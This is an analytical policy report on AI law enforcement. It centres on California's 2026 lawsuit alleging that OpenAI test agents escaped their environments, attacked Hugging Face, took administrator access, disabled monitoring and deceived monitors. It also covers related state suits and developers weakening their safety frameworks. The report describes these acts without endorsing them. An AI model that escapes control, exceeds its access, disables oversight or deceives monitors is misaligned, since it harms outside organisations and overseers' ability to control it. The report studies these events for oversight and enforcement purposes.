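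It is harder to say whether this amounts to disregard for safety. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and those are different faults. Staff who missed a sign may have been careless or overworked, while managers who ignored one would have knowingly put other people in danger. The decision to resume testing is stronger evidence for the state, because someone made it after seeing a problem. But the people who made it may not yet have understood that the agents had reached the internet.

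The complaint presents the attack as part of a pattern. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The known targets of similar attacks include databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases that hold health information. Agents also gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

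The difference between 27 and 80 does not prove that OpenAI hid anything. The company might have counted differently, still been investigating, or left out incidents that affected no one outside the company. The 80 incidents could also range from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to one that attacked a company. But the public cannot tell which explanation is right until OpenAI publishes a list, and the state says OpenAI has refused to give it details of all the incidents the company knows about.

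That refusal is the subject of a separate dispute. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state says it received publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes the state's claim as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

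California sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena. That is a short time to assemble records of dozens of technical incidents, and OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect details that could help hackers, but it could have given the state more than blog posts in that time. The lawsuit gives California another way to get the records, since a judge can order each side to hand over evidence.

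### What California wants from the court

California asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance by removing the danger. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the practices, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each customer who saw a misleading safety statement as a violation, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant. A judge can choose a lower amount.

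The court orders probably matter more than the money. OpenAI could satisfy an order based only on deception by describing its tests more modestly, as companies can in the FTC's advertising cases. An order to abate a nuisance could require the company to change the tests themselves. It might require continuous monitoring of every experiment that gives agents hacking tools, and a report to the state whenever an agent escapes. Few earlier orders contain AI controls of this kind, which would be easier to check than a general duty to act safely.

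The nuisance claim may also be the harder one to win. OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the environment that failed in July, so there is nothing left to abate. California answers that the danger continues because OpenAI keeps testing stronger models and similar attacks came to light after the one on Hugging Face. The court would also have to decide how much security is enough in a field where practices change every few months.

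Bonta repeated the accusations in his weekly newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports Pusateri's statement that since July OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

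OpenAI is right that other companies have the same problem. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to outside systems. According to CyberScoop, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain the models with written instructions. If the state's standard is correct, other developers may also be failing it.

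This argument is stronger on fairness than on liability, since a company isn't excused because its rivals behave similarly. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, judges the July attack the most serious of the known incidents in scope, sophistication and impact. If that is right, it is a good reason to begin with OpenAI. Suing one prominent company is also how general deterrence usually works, provided the others believe they could be next.

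OpenAI's openness is harder to assess. Much of what outsiders know about the attack comes from its August report, and the company let independent researchers study the incident though no law required it to. California has used some of OpenAI's disclosures against it. The state's complaint cites the company's report in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to disable monitoring, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could conclude that publishing less is safer, much as some New York employers declined to post audits of their hiring software.

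### State suits over ChatGPT's effects on users

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, seven weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land reports that the complaint is more than 80 pages long, contains ten counts, and names Altman personally along with five OpenAI entities. The state accuses OpenAI of selling a product it knew was unsafe while marketing it as reliable and suitable for children. The alleged harms include suicide, mass shootings, financial fraud and cognitive decline among minors.

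In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and commercial gain ahead of safety and disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company. It also alleges that ChatGPT collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight. Florida is suing under its consumer protection act and the common law, the rules judges have developed through past cases.

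Florida is seeking damages, the surrender of profits, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and an injunction that reportedly includes a bar on new models. A bar would cost a frontier developer far more than the penalties, because its revenue depends on keeping up with rivals' releases. It would also be poorly targeted, since the users Florida is concerned about are talking to models that OpenAI has already released. A judge would probably find it easier to order age checks or tests of how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user.

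Naming Altman as a defendant could give him a stronger reason to ask whether a model is ready, because he might have to pay personally, whereas OpenAI can treat a penalty as a cost of business. The SEC's cases against founders rely on the same incentive, although they involved alleged lies to investors rather than disputed judgments about safety.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to Boone, the states allege that ChatGPT harms children and misleads adults. Their examples include unsafe medical advice, replies that feed users' paranoia, and instructions for suicide or violence against others. They say the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. They also make claims about OpenAI's testing. The company replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

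These claims resemble Kentucky's claims against Character.AI and could lead to similar controls, such as limits on minors' accounts and better handling of conversations about self-harm. These controls could make ChatGPT much safer for teenagers, but they would do little to contain the agents OpenAI tests internally.

### Investigations that have not led to cases

The FTC sent its civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued, but it has alleged no violation. If it brings a case, it would probably compare the companies' safety statements with their practices, as California has done, because it currently prefers deception claims.

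Iowa is leading a separate inquiry by state officials. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

Like OpenAI's models, Anthropic's broke into outside systems, and Anthropic received the same kind of FTC demand, but no state appears to have sued it over those incidents. If Anthropic added controls similar to OpenAI's, a lawsuit can't be the only explanation for them.

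### What the companies changed, and when

The table lists officials' public steps alongside what the two developers did in 2026. It omits controls with no known date, such as OpenAI's framework for identifying agents that act against instructions.

| Date | Official step | Company's step |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT | |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
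| August 18 | | OpenAI announced new safeguards, a revision of its Preparedness Framework and slower training |
| August 26 | | OpenAI's report described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and added monitoring |
| Late August | | METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organization, published a report after OpenAI gave them access |
| September | California announced a formal investigation | |
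| September 25 | | OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models |
| September 30 | California served its subpoena | |
| October 1 | | OpenAI ended the pause |
| October 14 | Eight states sued OpenAI, and the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | |
| October 15 | | Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff |
| Mid-November | | OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors |
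| November 16 | California sued OpenAI | |

OpenAI made its first round of changes before any official had publicly announced an investigation of the attack. It already had strong reasons to act, because its agents had attacked another business, the press was covering the story, and its own research systems had been compromised. Its policy also called for action. OpenAI was preparing a model, Astra, which it had provisionally judged might have critical hacking abilities, and its August 18 announcement cited both Astra and the attack.

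The early dates don't rule out official pressure, however. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, Florida was already suing, and the 2025 agreement required senior OpenAI staff to be available to meet California's officials every quarter. Investigators may also have contacted the company privately weeks before the public announcement. The sequence shows that OpenAI did not need a lawsuit or even a public investigation to change its tests, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have made the same changes if it had expected no official response.

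The September pause is slightly better evidence against a direct effect. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, OpenAI announced the pause five days before California served its subpoena and ended it one day after. The subpoena therefore didn't cause the pause and prolonged it little, if at all. California's September investigation may have contributed to the decision to pause, but the company had also slowed its training in August, before that investigation became public.

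Outside assessment is the most substantial of the later controls because it lets people who don't work for the developer see its internal practices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not veto the reports of the METR staff it had admitted, but could require narrow redactions. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

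Anthropic made its announcement one day after the FTC sent its demand. A company could hardly negotiate access for six outsiders in a day, so the demand was probably not the cause, unless Anthropic knew it was coming. California's lawsuit probably did not prompt OpenAI's agreements either, because they came at about the same time as the suit and must have taken a while to arrange. But OpenAI reached them after California's investigation had begun and eight other states had sued. It also had Anthropic's example to follow and had already worked with METR in August.

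Only OpenAI's own statements support the claim that its test environments are now more isolated. The METR and Redwood report provides outside evidence about the incident but not about the repairs. The new assessors could eventually provide independent evidence about the repairs if their agreed scope includes them. Both developers chose these arrangements, and SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so they could later narrow or end outside access if their contracts allow it. A court order in California's case could make some of the controls binding.

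Enforcement has more clearly produced information. Before California investigated, the public knew of at most 27 losses of control. Investigators obtained a figure of more than 80, and the lawsuit made it public. The result is modest, since the state says it still lacks the details, but neither OpenAI's voluntary reports nor SB 53 had produced that figure.

Meta would be the best comparison for finding what caused the changes, because its models also gained access to other organizations' systems. If Meta tightened its tests as quickly as OpenAI without facing a comparable case, the cause at both companies would probably be the shock of the incidents, or pressure from customers and staff. If Meta changed little, the threat of enforcement would look more important, though OpenAI's attack was also larger and better known. California's lawsuit may provide more direct evidence, because the state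 can demand the internal messages in which OpenAI's managers discussed their reasons for each safeguard.

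## Whether enforcement targets the gravest risks of advanced AI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the only enforcement action described so far that focuses on a severe risk of advanced AI, the loss of control over AI agents. Nearly all the others concern everyday harms such as false advertising, discrimination and injury to chatbot users. Deception law can apply to severe risks when a developer breaks a published safety promise, but developers have weakened many of those promises.

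### Two lists of severe risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments a review of the evidence on AI risks. Besides lesser harms, it covers help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, but the company regained control, so the incident does not meet that definition.

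The other list is the definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It covers much the same dangers, but only if a single incident could cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The "red line" proposals summarized in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) add unauthorized self-replication, power-seeking and deception.

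Concealing dangerous capabilities makes the other risks harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when someone is testing them, so a developer could release a dangerous model without knowing it. A developer could also hide a danger it knows about.

### The cases by type of harm

The table sorts the 27 cases described in the earlier sections by the main harm that the authorities alleged.

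| Main harm alleged | Cases | Number | Severe risk involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers misled about what an AI product does | DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado, Cox Media Group, Pieces, Hello Digit | 7 | None |
| Investors or investment clients misled | Delphia, Global Predictions, Rimar, Presto, Joonko, Nate, Kubient | 7 | None |
| Discrimination or wrongful suspicion | Rite Aid, iTutorGroup, Earnest, Meta's housing ads | 4 | None |
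| Harm to chatbot users | Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI; Florida and a group of eight states against OpenAI | 4 | None, on a strict reading |
| Misuse of personal data to build models | Everalbum, Weight Watchers, Ring | 3 | None |
| Fake reviews | Rytr | 1 | None |
| AI agents escaping tests and attacking other systems | California against OpenAI | 1 | Cyberattack, loss of control and, in part, concealment |

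The table includes a case if a public authority sued or settled over an AI system, a company's claims about its AI business, or the data behind a model. Lawsuits that states brought together count as one case, as do civil and criminal charges over the same conduct. Rytr is included even though the FTC later set aside its order against the company. The table leaves out private lawsuits, investigations, warning letters, and frauds that used AI only as bait. Each case has one row, and the last column reflects everything the authority alleged.

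On this count, no case concerns biological or chemical weapons. One of the 27 cases, or just under 4 percent, concerns a cyberattack by an AI system, and it is also the only case about loss of control. That case also touches on concealment, since the state alleges, in a passage Boone quotes, that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The allegation is about hiding conduct rather than a capability, so a stricter count would include no concealment cases.

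California is also concerned about future harm, and its Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

The share depends somewhat on how cases are classified. Florida and the eight states allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged people to commit violence, and counting that as help with weapons would mean that three of the 27 cases touch a severe risk. Adding more cases would probably lower the share. Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases* lists two others, against accessiBe, which sells web accessibility software, and NGL Labs, which boasted of "world class AI content moderation", and neither involves a severe risk.

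Counting investigations would raise the share of enforcement aimed at the gravest risks. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic cover security incidents, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by several states for answers about the Hugging Face attack. These demands show that officials began paying more attention to loss of control in the second half of 2026, but so far only California has sued over it.

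Safeguards against biological weapons are the hardest to explain with the theory that enforcement drives controls. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers, including Anthropic, added such safeguards in 2025, although no agency had brought a case on the subject.

### Why older laws mostly reach everyday harms

Older laws usually require evidence that, for a severe risk, may not exist until it is too late to prevent the harm. Deception cases require a misleading statement. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the FTC's proposed policy on altered AI outputs, notes that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise. Discrimination cases require someone whom the company treated worse. An unfairness case can rest on likely injury, but the FTC set aside the Rytr order partly because the complaint had not shown that injury was likely.

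Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the developer never promised to check and nobody has misused the model, a regulator has no false statement, victim or injury to cite. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) notes a similar difficulty for employees who want to report such dangers, since novel AI risks often aren't clear legal violations. After an attack, a regulator would have plenty of evidence, but no penalty could undo the harm, and a company can't fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

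Agencies also prefer cases they can prove. One applicant exposed iTutorGroup's age limit by changing a birth date, and a test of Workado's detector disproved its advertised accuracy. To show that a model gives someone real help in making a biological weapon, an agency would need specialists in biology and some agreement on how much help is too much. Even Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hinder people trying to make such weapons.

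Scholars who want to extend the older laws have also concentrated on everyday harms. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) applies the ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP) to discrimination and to chatbots that make things up. In one of its examples, a mortgage company's chatbot misstates a borrower's repayment terms.

Public nuisance law, which California is using against OpenAI, is the main exception because it can reach a continuing danger.

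### Safety promises as enforceable statements

Deception law avoids most of these problems if the developer has made a promise. Suppose a developer announces that before releasing any new model, it tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a hospital chain buys its model partly for that reason. If the developer skipped the tests, its statement misled a customer. A regulator could bring a case without showing that anyone made a weapon, or even that the model could have helped. It would need to prove only that the developer made the statement and that it was false and mattered to customers.

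*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that companies gave the White House in 2023. It cites the FTC's cases under Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for protecting Europeans' personal data. Companies could choose whether to join, but those that falsely claimed to comply were deceiving people.

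The argument is sound in principle, but agencies have made little use of it for AI safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on how well they had kept their commitments, and the scores ranged from 13 to 83 percent. No agency appears to have charged a low scorer with deception. One reason may be the wording of the commitments. Kelley Drye noted that terms such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies wiggle room. An agency would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not care how its developer tests for weapons risks, though a large business customer probably would.

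Critics of this approach object that it punishes the developers who publish the most. Suppose three developers skip the same test. The first had promised to run it on every model, the second had promised to "consider appropriate testing", and the third had promised nothing. All three created the same danger, but only the first has plainly deceived anyone, so it would have good reason to make vaguer promises in future.

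Supporters can reply that some developers must now make promises, because California, New York and Illinois require the largest ones to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including outside assessment and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

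This reply addresses developers that omit a topic, but not those that cover it vaguely. The law requires a developer to describe its approach to each topic but doesn't prescribe one. A developer could write that outside experts assess its models "where appropriate", which would cover the topic and be almost impossible to violate. A developer may also redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes and justifies what it removed.

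### How developers reworded their frameworks

If developers are escaping liability by promising less, the commitments in their frameworks should weaken over time. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, using AI models to help classify the changes. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

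Some of the changes make promises harder to enforce. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" progress in AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It later removed the number and the years and referred only to "historical rates". A regulator might prove that the rate had doubled, but would struggle to prove that progress had accelerated substantially. OpenAI replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to its own discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI said in February 2025 what it "would" do but used more discretionary language by August.

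Developers often left these changes out of their accounts of what they had revised. Zhu compared the eight revisions that came with a changelog or announcement against that document. Developers did not specifically identify 64 percent of the material changes, and they did not even hint at 30 percent. They were more likely to leave out weakened commitments (70 percent) than strengthened ones (52 percent).

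The timing doesn't suggest that legal risk was the main cause of the changes. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 and made it an offense for a large developer to break its own framework. If fear of the law was driving the changes, developers should have weakened more commitments after that date. Of the commitments that changed, 78 percent were weakened in earlier revisions and 72 percent in later ones. But twelve revisions are too few to settle the question, and developers had time to prepare because the governor had signed the law the previous September.

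Competition explains the changes better. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy. Model Republic also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient because investors would not tolerate the cost.

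Zhu's figures also warrant some caution. AI models made by Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, did much of the classification, and no one else classified the changes independently. The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. Counting those, just under half of the changes were weakenings. A company might also improve its internal practice while simplifying the public document.

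Vaguer commitments give regulators less to enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change within 30 days, but a general justification can leave out which commitments changed. Zhu proposes making developers list each change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Developers could still weaken their commitments, but customers and officials would see it happen.

### Penalties compared with revenue

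SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.8 percent of one quarter's sales for any developer subject to the law's full duties. For a developer with sales of $10 billion a quarter, it would be 0.01 percent, or about 13 minutes of sales.

The gain from a violation could be far larger. Suppose this bigger developer is deciding whether to delay a release for a month of extra safety tests, and the delay would cost 5 percent of that month's sales, or about $167 million. A single $1 million penalty would not make the tests worthwhile, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The state would have to prove about 167 violations at the maximum rate to match the cost of the delay.

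The older laws can bring larger penalties if a court counts each misled customer as a violation. With a million misled customers, the maximum California could seek from each defendant would equal a quarter of this developer's quarterly sales.

Small penalties can sometimes work, as the fines on paper mills did. Customers and investors may also react badly if a frontier developer is found to have broken its safety rules. A court could delay the developer's next release, which would probably worry it more than any penalty in SB 53. The objection that penalties are too small therefore holds for SB 53 on its own but is weaker against enforcement as a whole.

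### Whether courts can set technical remedies

A judge who orders OpenAI to make its tests safe has to define "safe". The order might specify how to isolate a test environment, which actions a monitor must flag, and when staff must shut an agent down. These details could be out of date within months, while FTC orders often last twenty years. If the judge instead orders "reasonable" safeguards, the company may disagree with the state about whether it has complied, as happened with several privacy orders.

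Orders addressing severe risks would face a problem that the earlier orders didn't, because a model that recognizes tests might behave well during an assessment and differently in use. The reviewer of Meta's housing ads could check a percentage, and the advertising system wasn't trying to influence the result. A court would therefore need to require monitoring during ordinary use and checks that agents cannot switch the monitors off, as well as tests.

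Outside assessors could supply some of the missing expertise. Ball (2025) proposes that government authorize and oversee private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from tort lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Specialists could then update the standards faster than a court could.

The proposal, however, would shield certified developers from some private lawsuits, so lax certification could leave victims unable to sue. A developer could also choose the least demanding certifier, and Facebook's privacy assessments showed that a favorable review can mean little. Government oversight of the certifiers would help only if the government had staff who could tell good assessments from bad ones.

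The problem is again the skills of public officials. California and New York are building AI enforcement units, and Ziosi and coauthors say in their Carnegie Endowment report that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. The contributors' careers show how hard it may be to keep experts in government. One coauthor, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another contributor has moved to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

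Courts can avoid some of the technical questions by asking for information first. A judge could require OpenAI to log every escape, report each one to the state within a few days and pay an independent expert to investigate the cause. These duties wouldn't become outdated when a new model appeared. After a year of reports, the judge would be better able to order specific safeguards.

### Whether everyday controls help with severe risks

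Cases about everyday harms could still reduce severe risks if they led companies to build controls that work for both. The argument is strongest for incident response and sign-off. OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had given someone a clear duty to investigate the early warning signs and the power to halt the tests. Rite Aid's order required the same kind of ordinary management control for face recognition.

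Experience responding to data breaches can also help companies handle AI incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified the affected organizations after the attack. Data breach laws have made such notices routine for many companies, and a team that has handled breaches already knows how to preserve records, find out who was affected and contact them.

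Monitoring designed for consumer protection applies less easily to the gravest risks. A system that flags an account for mass-producing fake reviews could also flag one that repeatedly asks about dangerous pathogens. But Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful answers by splitting a request into smaller steps, which a monitor that checks replies one at a time might miss. A model that tries to hide its behavior is harder still to monitor, because most consumer monitoring systems look for mistakes rather than deliberate evasion.

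The greatest weakness of consumer controls is that they usually cover only products customers use, so a developer could fully satisfy Florida and the eight states and still lose control of an experimental model.

Companies also learn about everyday and severe risks in different ways. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will probably do so many times, and its developer can use the complaints to improve it. But a developer can't safely wait for complaints about biological weapons. It has to look for the danger before release, with specialists whom a consumer protection case would give it little reason to hire. If the company has few safety staff, pressure over consumer harms might even take them away from this work, although nobody appears to have measured this.

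Everyday controls reduce severe risks most when companies apply them to internal models as well as released ones. Few enforcement actions so far would require this. Even Rite Aid's order covers only systems the company uses on the public. An order in California's case requiring monitoring, logs and the power to stop tests inside OpenAI would be the first to apply these controls where the July attack began.
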